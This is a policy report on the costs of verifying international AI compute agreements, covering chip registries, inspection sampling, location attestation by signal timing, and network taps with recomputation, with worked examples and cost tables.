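# The Cost of Verifying AI Compute Across Countries

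## What compute verification checks, and the kinds of cost it creates

Compute verification means checking whether a state or company uses its AI chips as it has declared. "AI compute" means these specialized chips and the data centers around them, which train and run large AI models. Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would ban, license or monitor the largest uses of this hardware, because they worry about catastrophic misuse and about AI systems escaping human control. As in arms control, a state that complies while its rival cheats may end up worse off than if it had never signed, so neither side will sign unless it can check the other.

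Verifying AI compute takes money, trained staff, and access to buildings that companies and armies would rather keep closed, and it puts secrets at risk. Nobody appears to have published a budget for a complete international scheme. The available figures mix measured costs from comparable work, engineers' estimates for equipment that is partly unbuilt, and illustrative calculations, so it would be a mistake to add them together.

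### Two states and one declaration

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to declare every training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) above 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. State A then declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which took ninety days on 20,000 H100-equivalents in one building. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 20,000 of them draw about 20 megawatts. Fast cables join A's chips into a cluster so that they can share one job, and the data center is the building that supplies the cluster with power and cooling.

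State B is the verifier here because it checks whether State A's declaration is true. State A is the inspected party, called the "prover" in technical papers. When B declares a run of its own, the two swap roles.

B must first confirm that the 20,000 chips exist and stay where they are. A count on one day proves little if A can move half of them the next week. B also wants to know where A's new chips go, since A could buy another 20,000 next year and put them in an undeclared building.

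Even if all the chips are present, B still has to find out what they did for the ninety days. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, counts one H100-equivalent as about 10^15 FLOP per second in its cluster data. At that speed, A's cluster could have performed up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, three times what A declared. Much of the gap may be idle time, because chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data. But the gap is ten times the threshold, which leaves plenty of room for a second run. So B has to confirm that the declared run happened as described and account for the rest of the chips' time. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, treat these as separate goals. They add that if the agreement requires safety tests, B must also be able to trust the results and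 know which model they belong to.

All of this tells B about only one building. A could have another, and even perfect records from the declared site (the data center that A reported) wouldn't reveal it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the verifier's work into the same three parts: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds fall. If it does, B is monitoring only the compute that A chose to show. But the parts help one another. If every new chip goes into a declared site, B needs only one thorough search, when the agreement starts, because nothing can reach a hidden site afterwards.

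### Why chips are checkable at all

Data and algorithms would be very hard to verify because they fit on a drive and anyone who has them can copy them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons why compute is different: developers of the most capable models need it, its physical presence is easy to notice, one party can withhold it from another, engineers can measure it, and few firms control it.

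*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data-center economics, reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips by December 2025, with more than 200 megawatts of capacity. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

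Two of the five reasons are weaker than they look. Compute is easy to detect only in large quantities, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms keep reducing the quantity a developer needs for a given capability. Compute is also hard to withhold. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) similarly cautions that the machine locations in its data do not show who uses the machines, since many are open to remote customers through the cloud. In the two-state case, A's companies could rent 20,000 chips in a third country, where B's inspectors would never check them. That is a reason to want more countries in the agreement, apart from cost.

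### How the threshold sets the amount of work

A compute threshold is the level above which an agreement's rules apply. Drafters can set it in FLOP, which counts the total operations in a computation, or in FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. A threshold in FLOP applies to a training run, while one in FLOP per second applies to a cluster, regardless of what it is running.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain numbers: Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). In the table, "regulated" means monitored in Scher and colleagues' proposal and licensed in Miotti and colleagues' and Aguirre's.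 The chip counts in brackets are calculated by assuming that each H100 performs 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Proposal | Regulated: total FLOP | Regulated: cluster | Prohibited: total FLOP | Prohibited: cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 16 H100s | 10^24 | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no figure | no figure | 10^25 | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
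| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

The regulated levels run from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. Sixteen H100s, which fit in a single rack, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week at full speed but would need about twenty years to reach 10^25. A verifier enforcing the lower threshold therefore has to track clusters small enough to fit in a university basement, which it could ignore under the higher one. Baker and colleagues deliberately stay near the upper end, considering only uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

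A lower threshold covers more sites and owners, and makes the search much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim (2023) that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 for data centers that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents. These figures include data centers of every sort, but only labeled ones. Still, they suggest that lowering the threshold from 10 megawatts to 0.1 would multiply the number of places a verifier must rule out by roughly 8 to 90.

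The parties may have to lower the threshold over time to cover the same danger, because models below a fixed threshold become more capable as algorithms improve. Each reduction would add to the work of verification.

### Five kinds of cost

What a wider agreement would cost depends on what each item of spending grows with. Five kinds behave differently enough to keep apart.

- *Shared fixed cost* is what the parties pay once, however many of them there are. It covers research, a secretariat, and the analysts and software that make sense of the data.
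- *Cost per country* comes with each new member. Somebody has to pass laws that let inspectors in, set up an office to collect declarations, and take stock of the chips already on the territory.
- *Cost per site* comes with each declared data center: cameras, power sensors, travel, and perhaps inspectors who stay.
- *Cost per unit of compute* grows with the number of chips or the amount of work they do. One example is the network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data on a cable for later checking. Another is recomputation, in which the verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work and needs trusted chips to do it.
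- *Search cost* is the price of looking for undeclared sites. It depends on how much territory and how many plausible buildings there are, and on how small a site the verifier has to find. A country with no declared data centers can still be expensive to search.

The shared fixed cost is the most uncertain of the five because much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list network taps, analog sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures and small jointly secured clusters among the things that still have to be designed, built or identified. For verification built into or around the chips, the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates that start at tens of millions of dollars and two years to reach production at scale, but some experts think it cannot be done at all. Because the experts disagree about feasibility, their views cannot be meaningfully averaged into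 a budget figure.

A cost per unit of compute is a problem because the total rises as compute grows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the world's AI compute has reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents after growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a more recent series, shows the computing power of newly sold chips doubling every nine months. If a verifier's spending rose in proportion to compute and the price of each check didn't fall, its bill for newly installed chips would also double every nine months.

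Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need hardly any new technology, so a small group of states could start with them cheaply. Baker and colleagues caution that how well these methods work depends on how many accomplices a cheating state needs and how loyal those people are.

Verification also imposes losses on the inspected party that would not appear in an inspectorate's budget. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate, from a financial model, that a 100-megawatt data center with recent chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If fitting monitoring equipment stopped such a site for a week (a duration assumed here for illustration), the owner would lose around $45 million in revenue. The loss of secrecy is harder to price. A power sensor or a network tap that shows B what A's chips are doing may also reveal how A trains its models, and even a site's location or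 capacity can be sensitive. Much of the research cost comes from developing checks that reveal less.

### Economies of scale and of scope

With economies of scale, the cost per unit falls as more of the same thing is done. In verification, this applies most to fixed costs that states can share, such as design. Once two states have designed and vetted a network tap, a tenth state can use it with little further design work, provided it trusts the tap. Other kinds of cost fall less, because every data center needs its own cameras, though these may be cheaper when bought in bulk.

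Economies of scope mean that doing several tasks together costs less than doing them separately. An inspector who visits a site to count chips can check the seals on the power sensors during the same visit, and good records of new chips shorten the search for hidden ones. Lack of trust again limits these savings, because a state may let an official read serial numbers but refuse the same official access to the network cables, and the inspections then need two teams.

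### Who holds the compute

These costs would fall unevenly across countries because the chips are very unevenly distributed. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, updated in October 2026, uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, but it was measuring the performance of known clusters, so the two figures for China do not show that its share fell.

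The American share of new compute seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's yearly figures, puts it at 60 to 63% in 2022–2024 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The newsletter also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but under 10% of the computing power. If each chip takes the same amount of work to verify, China would require about twice as much work as its share of compute suggests.

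The numbers drop quickly after these two. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute, by the Carnegie study's figures for 2025, and Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI site in operation. Lehdonvirta, Hawkins and Wu of the University of Oxford found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries and almost none in more than 150 others, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*. Their 2025 count covers the public clouds of nine American, Chinese and European providers, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. It leaves out clusters that companies or governments keep for themselves, so the true number of host countries is probably somewhat higher.

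Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A verifier with access to those five companies' records would start with information on most of the world's AI compute.

National totals are much less certain than precise percentages make them look. According to the World Bank's *Compute*, companies keep the details of their hardware confidential, governments treat them as a security matter, and countries have no common way of reporting. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese cluster data as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one from chip supply and one from the needs of Chinese AI models, both near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But the analysts are confident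 only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because of smuggled chips and chips that Chinese users reach remotely. Even a 10% error in that total would be 280,000 H100-equivalents, or fourteen clusters the size of the one that state A declared.

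## Counting AI chips and tracking where they go

In the two-state example, B must track A's 20,000 chips and any that A buys later. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed an early scheme for verifying training runs that relies partly on this kind of tracking. Firmware on the chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), developers would keep records showing which run produced those weights, and someone would monitor the chip supply chain. The saved weights and records only help with chips the verifier knows about, so the scheme fails if a state can amass untracked ones.

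### One chip, from the fab to the scrap heap

A chip starts in a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, already requires fabs to report quarterly on certain chip designers they manufacture for, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). For an international agreement, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes adding inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, so that a verifier could compare a fab's declared capacity with its actual output. Doing all of this by hand takes a lot of labor. Companies used to have employees watch over a production run and follow the chips to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much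 Bigger Concern For Chips*.

Next, a packaging plant mounts the bare chip beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply it with data. A verifier could check the packager's reported number of finished chips against the memory makers' deliveries, which should match. Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose entering each chip in a central registry when it is made. The entry would record the chip's serial number and declared use, and later every change of owner or location. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that states keep of their nuclear material.

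Chips become harder to track once they are for sale. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and others go through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Each sale produces an invoice, an export filing, a bill of lading or air waybill, and an entry in the receiving warehouse's log. Exporters, carriers and customs offices keep these documents anyway, so the extra cost is in getting access to them and matching them up. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could automate much of the review. They don't think anyone could follow every chip through every reseller, so they would trace a random sample. They also warn that a seller can forge the documents.

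When a chip reaches a data center, the operator can log its serial number and its place in a rack. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in one of its authorization programs. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, so for most buyers BIS has records of what exporters have shipped but not of which chips are currently in the data center.

Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, A would remove about 90 chips a year from its cluster, and it could remove working chips too by claiming they were broken. Scher and colleagues suggest in their draft agreement that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so nobody can repair them and use them in an unmonitored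 building.

Published prices for these steps are scarce. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the cost of managing a registry as small. That is plausible for the database itself, which would need tens of millions of entries, but checking that the entries are true would cost more.

### Why tracking is cheapest at the factory

The early stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on very few companies and facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, as of 2026 TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips need, with no alternative at comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge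 AI chips. By contrast, the low estimate for the number of data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts is 335.

A verifier could therefore watch nearly all new production with fewer than twenty inspection teams, however many countries the chips later go to. Of the five kinds of cost, this is mostly a shared fixed cost, and a new member without fabs adds almost nothing to it. But a treaty between A and B won't give inspectors access to TSMC's plants if neither country has authority over them.

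China's own AI chip production weakens the argument, because a registry that started at TSMC would miss chips made in Chinese fabs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported in 2025 on Chinese efforts to triple AI chip output in 2026 and pointed to the rise of the designer Cambricon. It also judged that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei were far behind their American rivals in quality and scale. The ownership figures put a rough upper limit on how much the registry would miss. If China holds about 10% of the computing power installed since 2022, or 18% of the chips, and exports few of its own, its domestic production can't exceed those shares. But the figures cover past sales, and the limit would rise if Chinese output grew faster than everyone else's.

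An agreement that included China could send inspectors to its fabs too. Undeclared fabs would be harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab can't make frontier AI chips today because it would be too complex and large to hide, and Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking EUV machines could prevent covert production for years. Both judgments depend on the compute threshold. If a dangerous model needs less computation, older manufacturing methods may be good enough, and a factory using them is easier to build unnoticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) had already identified local manufacture and older chips as ways to evade a verifier who relies on customs data.

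### Counting chips in the building

Scher and Thiergart propose two ways to track chips after delivery. The first uses in-person visits and cameras and could start within about a year. The second requires chips with built-in location verification, which they estimate is at least two years away if it has to withstand a determined state.

To count chips physically, each state reports its data centers and lists the chips in them. Inspectors then visit and check a random sample against the list. Avellar and Grunewald, who designed a similar procedure for exported chips, propose that the operator send serial numbers and a rack map in advance. The inspectors should also test whether the equipment works. In a 2026 US indictment, prosecutors allege that smugglers prepared dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. Switching on a chip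 and having it produce a cryptographic signature takes longer than reading a sticker, but the signature is much harder to fake.

B does not have to check all 20,000 chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing and B picks *k* of them at random, the chance that at least one of the missing chips is in the sample is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that all *k* picks do so is (1 − *f*)^*k*. If A has moved 1% of its chips, or 200 of them, the chance that 300 picks all miss the moved chips is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so B has about a 95% chance of noticing.

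The formula does not include the number of chips in the fleet. It assumes that B might pick the same chip twice, and correcting for this makes the required sample slightly smaller in small fleets. The table gives the corrected sample sizes for a 95% chance of catching a 1% shortfall.

| Chips on the list | Chips missing | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 296 |
| 20 million | 200,000 | 299 |

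Big data centers need much less inspection per chip. Inspectors have to check a quarter of the chips at a 1,000-chip site, but only about 1.5% at A's site. A low compute threshold adds a lot of inspection work, because it brings in many small sites that each need nearly as large a sample as a big one.

B can be misled by applying the same arithmetic to a whole country or the world. One percent of 20 million chips is 200,000, enough for ten clusters like A's. B cares about a fixed number of missing chips, which is a smaller fraction of a larger fleet. To have a 95% chance of detecting that 20,000 chips are missing from a fleet of 20 million, B would need to sample about 3,000. Those chips could be spread over hundreds of buildings, in which case most of the cost would come from travel and access.

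The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize every fake. If they spot only half of them, the sample needed to detect a 1% shortfall doubles to about 600. A also must not know in advance which chips B will pick, or A could borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the gaps.

To keep the count valid after inspectors leave, Scher and Thiergart add security cameras pointed at the chips, tamper-evident seals, and jointly monitored exits, which have a precedent in the START nuclear arms treaties. Avellar and Grunewald would place every camera in view of another, so that a second camera records anyone who covers the first. They also consider inspections by live video, which avoid travel but are easier to stage, especially now that software can generate a convincing fake feed in real time.

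B could also have chips sent to its inspectors. Under Avellar and Grunewald's "random return requests", the verifier names some serial numbers and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They argue the requests would add little to the ordinary replacement of broken chips. That holds for a sample spread over a national fleet, but 300 requests to A's one site would be more than three times its usual 90 replacements a year. The embassy would also need secure storage and staff who can tell a real chip from a replica.

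### Timing a chip's reply

With location attestation, B doesn't need to enter the building. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied. The delay limits how far away it can be, because signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the limit is

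*D* = 200 × *T*

where *D* is the greatest possible distance in kilometers and *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the round trip takes 6 milliseconds, *T* is 3 and the chip is within 600 kilometers of the landmark. Several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap.

The result is usually precise to between about 10 and 1,000 kilometers, according to IAPS, depending on the method and the number of landmarks. Satellite navigation can be accurate to a few meters, but IAPS rejects it because an attacker can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment and the signal may not reach a chip inside a data center. Timing is an imprecise measure of distance because internet traffic takes winding routes. In IAPS's data, a round trip averaged about 356 milliseconds from Seoul to Shanghai and about 349 from Seoul to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as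 far away.

Using more landmarks makes location estimates more accurate. An unsigned design note with the same title cites research whose estimates came within about 100 kilometers of the true location using 80 landmarks in Europe, with similar results using 450 in the United States.

The published cost estimates are low. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The landmark range matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. By this report's calculation, the landmarks would cost 12 to 62 cents per chip per year if spread over the roughly 20 million AI chips in the world. IAPS's 2024 study gave a lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a system and run it for several years. The $2.5–12.5 million range seems safer to use, but even that may be too low for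 fine precision everywhere, since 450 landmarks served the United States alone.

### What engineers have built, and how an owner could cheat

Developers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google as landmarks, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is now developing this kind of location check, which should appear first on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia's existing fleet-management software is optional, and the chip's operator installs it and can remove it. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls instead for always-on mechanisms, with chips that stop working unless they can prove their location. A US bill would require location checks on exported chips but does not specify the method.

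*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes another test, in which researchers timed signals to a rented cloud chip and compared the results with its true location and eleven false ones. The timings were consistent with the true location and ruled out all but two of the false ones. This is encouraging for a method that relied on ordinary internet measurements, but the experiment covered only one true site.

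An owner who wants to cheat can slow the replies down, which widens the circle and makes the chip's location vaguer. The verifier can deal with that by treating any slow reply as a failure. A relay is more troublesome. The owner puts a small device in the approved place and forwards the landmark's questions over a private fiber line to a chip somewhere else. Honest replies vary in speed, so the verifier has to accept some slow ones, and the relay can hide in that allowance. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, express the distance it can hide as

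*d* = *c* × (*T*max − *T*min) / 2

where *c* is the speed of light in fiber, *T*max is the slowest round trip that the verifier accepts and *T*min is the fastest honest one. Every millisecond of allowance hides about 100 kilometers of fiber. The fiber itself needn't be expensive. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 100 kilometers away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month to lease.

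Rajaraman and colleagues try to shrink the allowance by putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package and a private 5G cell at each approved site. Replies then bypass the owner's computers and most of the internet. In their simulations, the allowance fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply that came through a 300-kilometer relay. With ordinary 5G, it could reject every reply only once the relay reached 2,000 kilometers. A chip that passes gets a short-term permit to keep computing, and one that fails must stop until it passes. Nobody has built the system yet, and the simulations had only one chip per cell, whereas a real cell would serve hundreds or thousands. The design would also change how costs are divided, because each site would need its own private cell, while landmarks are shared between sites.

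The remaining imprecision matters more to B than it would to a customs officer. Export enforcement mostly involves checking whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and a margin of 100 or 200 kilometers is often good enough for that. B wants to know whether the chips are in one particular building, and the timings might hardly change if A moved them to a warehouse thirty kilometers away. The method also doesn't cover chips in transit or in storage, which can't respond because they have no power. Attestation is better suited to deciding where to send inspectors than to replacing them. B could monitor all the chips continuously and visit when some stop responding or give unusual responses. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining attestation with inspections in this way.

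### Keys, old chips and the chip's maker

All these timing methods assume that the secret key stays in the chip. If A's engineers can extract it, they can load it into another device at the declared site and use the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in existing chips, including the H100, would stay secret if a capable state had the chip and attacked it. MIRI, the institute where they wrote their work, repeated the warning in its 2026 *Summary* of it.

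Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest identifying each chip by small physical quirks of its hardware, which would leave no key to steal. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Scher and Thiergart's preferred fix is a sealed box around the chip and a small secure processor. Forcing the box open would destroy the chip. They expect development to take one to two years, and manufacturing the boxes and fitting them to existing chips to take another year. Fitting them requires access to each chip, so B would first have to know where the chips are.

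The main difficulty with chips that customers bought before any agreement is finding out where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe millions of chips that nobody has tracked centrally. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from the companies that build servers. These records can account for much of the stock, but some chips have no publicly known owner, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that governments may press their companies to falsify the records.

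Growth in the world's compute does little to help B with old chips, because the threshold is an absolute amount. If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would supply only about 9% of it two years from now, but 1% of today's stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents would still be enough for eight clusters like A's. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) also points out that newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so a cheating developer could add unregistered older chips to registered new ones and cross the threshold unnoticed.

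Both sides have reason to distrust the chip's maker. If an American company makes the chips and installs the keys, a Chinese verifier has to trust that the company didn't keep copies, which could be used to answer location checks for chips that are somewhere else. A Chinese owner, meanwhile, worries that the location check gives American intelligence a way into the chips. In 2025 China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors.

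Scher and Thiergart propose that the parties examine the chip designs together, test finished chips and watch the fabs for tampering. That would take years and require companies to show their most valuable designs to a rival state. Counting chips by hand avoids most of this, since an inspector can count racks and test hardware without relying on the maker's keys. But inspectors would need regular access to the building, which A may be just as reluctant to give.

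## Checking what declared data centers are used for

Once B has counted A's 20,000 chips, it still has to find out what they did for ninety days. B can't tell by looking at them, because a server training a banned model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A could hand over its code, data and model, but those are the secrets it most wants to keep from B.

Network taps are one way around this problem. The chips in a large cluster have to exchange data with one another and with the outside world, so a trustworthy record of that traffic limits what A can claim about the work. Cankaya describes a complete system of this kind in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, and thinks engineers could build most of it from parts already on sale. Nobody has built the whole system yet.

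### From declaration to recomputation

A first declares what the cluster is for, including the model, the code and the data. The parties then install taps on the cables to compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short string computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash. The taps send the hashes to B, while A keeps the original data.

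Since B holds the hashes, A can't secretly rewrite its records later. A also writes a manifest, a list that matches each stretch of hashes to a declared task.

Weeks or months later, B picks some stretches at random and asks A for the originals. These go into a small guarded cluster inside A's building, connected to outside networks only by a few closely watched links. The cluster checks the originals against the hashes, repeats the computation, and compares the result with the one A recorded. Finally, software screens the work against the agreement's rules, for example to see whether it was training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests).

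Both sides have to trust the computers that do the recomputation. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that all parties trust for this "a tall order". Cankaya proposes three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All three get the same inputs and must reach the same verdict before anything leaves the room. This removes the need for a chip that everyone trusts, but it fails if the three clusters have the same flaw. They should therefore come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible.

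If A can't produce an original that matches its hash, A fails the check. If the recomputed result differs from the recorded one, A may have lied about the work, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three clusters disagree, the verdict is not released and the parties investigate. Cankaya worries about ambiguous mismatches, because a cheater could blame a malfunction, and a verifier that treated every bug as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would have to measure the false-alarm rate before relying on the system and agree in advance how to investigate.

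Recomputation also has to give the same numbers, exactly or very nearly. AI chips round their arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. According to Cankaya, A can deal with this by recording the chip type, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how it spread the work over the chips, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference.

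Checks on training are less developed, which matters because A declared a training run. In the discussion under *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the forum version of the draft, one reply suggests starting with checks on inference and audits of finished models until training checks are ready.

### What each side learns

B receives hashes, the verdicts on the samples it picked, and any general labels that A agrees to share, such as "prompt completion" or "file download". It does not receive A's model, code or customer data. If a check finds a violation, the guarded cluster can release only the hashes of the offending data, and the parties then have to decide what else B may see.

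A learns which stretches B chose and sees everything B receives. A splitter, a simple component that divides the light in an optical fiber, sends each side a copy of the taps' output. A recomputes the hashes from its own records to confirm that the taps sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies a similar idea to a gateway at the data center's edge. The paper gives a schematic design for the gateway and does not address whether the declared work complies with an agreement.

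A faces the most risk in the guarded cluster, where computers that B trusts handle A's secrets directly. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. This is one reason to keep the cluster small, perhaps three racks, because guards can protect it far more strictly than they could a whole data center.

The main risk for B is traffic that the taps don't capture. They cover only the cables they are attached to, so B also needs assurance that nothing else carries information in or out. Even on a monitored cable, some details of the traffic can vary without any declared reason, and information could be hidden in that variation. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) calls the amount that could be hidden this way the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough by themselves.

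### The price of the taps

The same work, last updated in April 2026, estimates prices part by part. It begins with a pod, a group of 32 servers holding 256 Nvidia chips in total. A pod running a language model at full capacity produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. Each token takes up about 250 bytes once software has packaged it for sending, so the pod sends out about 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, a second. A site with 200,000 chips has just under 800 pods, which together send out about 600 gigabits a second.

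Cankaya multiplies this by 100, to 60 terabits a second, to allow for whatever else crosses the edge of a real site. At 400 gigabits a second per tap, that takes 150 taps. Each needs two transceivers, which convert light into electrical signals and back, and one FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits:

300 × $450 + 150 × $5,000 = $885,000

The reference site is xAI's Colossus 1, which has 200,000 chips and cost about $9.3 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. The parts would add roughly 0.01% to its cost, or 0.1% if they turned out ten times as expensive.

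The calculation assumes a site that serves users. For training, according to Cankaya, the monitored perimeter may have to enclose the whole cluster, or else the taps have to reach the much busier networks inside the building. One of these, the network between pods, can carry about 205 terabits a second from a single pod. Recording all of that would take an impossible amount of storage, so the taps would record a random sample. Splitters go on all 256 fibers that leave the pod, and an optical switch connects one fiber at a time to an FPGA, in an order A can't predict. The switch costs $10,000–15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. With smaller parts, Cankaya estimates a total of about $25,000 per pod, which adds 0.2% to the pod's cost of about $12 million.

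Tapping links deeper in the pod is more expensive, up to 1.5% of the data center's cost. Many of the short links there use a cheap type of fiber that doesn't tolerate splitting, and much of the expense comes from replacing the transceivers. Ordering suitable transceivers from the start would cost about 0.1%, compared with about 1% for a full replacement later. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap a chip's connections to its memory or to other chips, and focus on taps at the level of servers and above. Tapping copper links inside a rack would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and it would take at least a year before manufacturing could start. Newer racks connect more chips by copper, so taps inside the building will probably capture less of the work over time.

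Taps on the storage network record when the cluster loads data or saves a model. Cankaya's estimate of their cost is 0.3–0.5% of the data center's cost in the main text, but 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The prices of the listed parts (FPGAs for $15,000–30,000 and receivers for $20,000–30,000) support the lower range. They match the higher range only if new transceivers are added at about $40,000 per pod, although the appendix describes that range as excluding them.

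The table applies these estimates to A's site, which would have about 78 pods and cost about $930 million at the same price per chip as Colossus 1.

| Where the taps are | What they record | Share of site cost | Parts for A's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the building | All traffic in and out | about 0.01% | about $90,000 |
| Storage network | Data and models loaded or saved | 0.3–0.5% (main text) or 0.6–0.75% (appendix) | $2.8–4.7 million or $5.6–7 million |
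| Between pods | A random sample | about 0.2% | about $2 million |
| Optical links inside pods | A random sample | up to 1.5% | up to $14 million |

Taps inside the pods also catch traffic going to other pods, so A's site wouldn't need both of the last two. The most expensive combination costs about $21 million, or 2.3% of the site's cost. Cankaya's target is for the hardware and its deployment to cost under 5% of what the monitored compute costs, and ideally under 1%.

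These are paper estimates and cover only the parts. The German stock exchange uses 60 similar devices to record and timestamp trading traffic, which shows that the speed and reliability are achievable. But the exchange chose its own supplier, and nobody expects a rival state to tamper with the devices.

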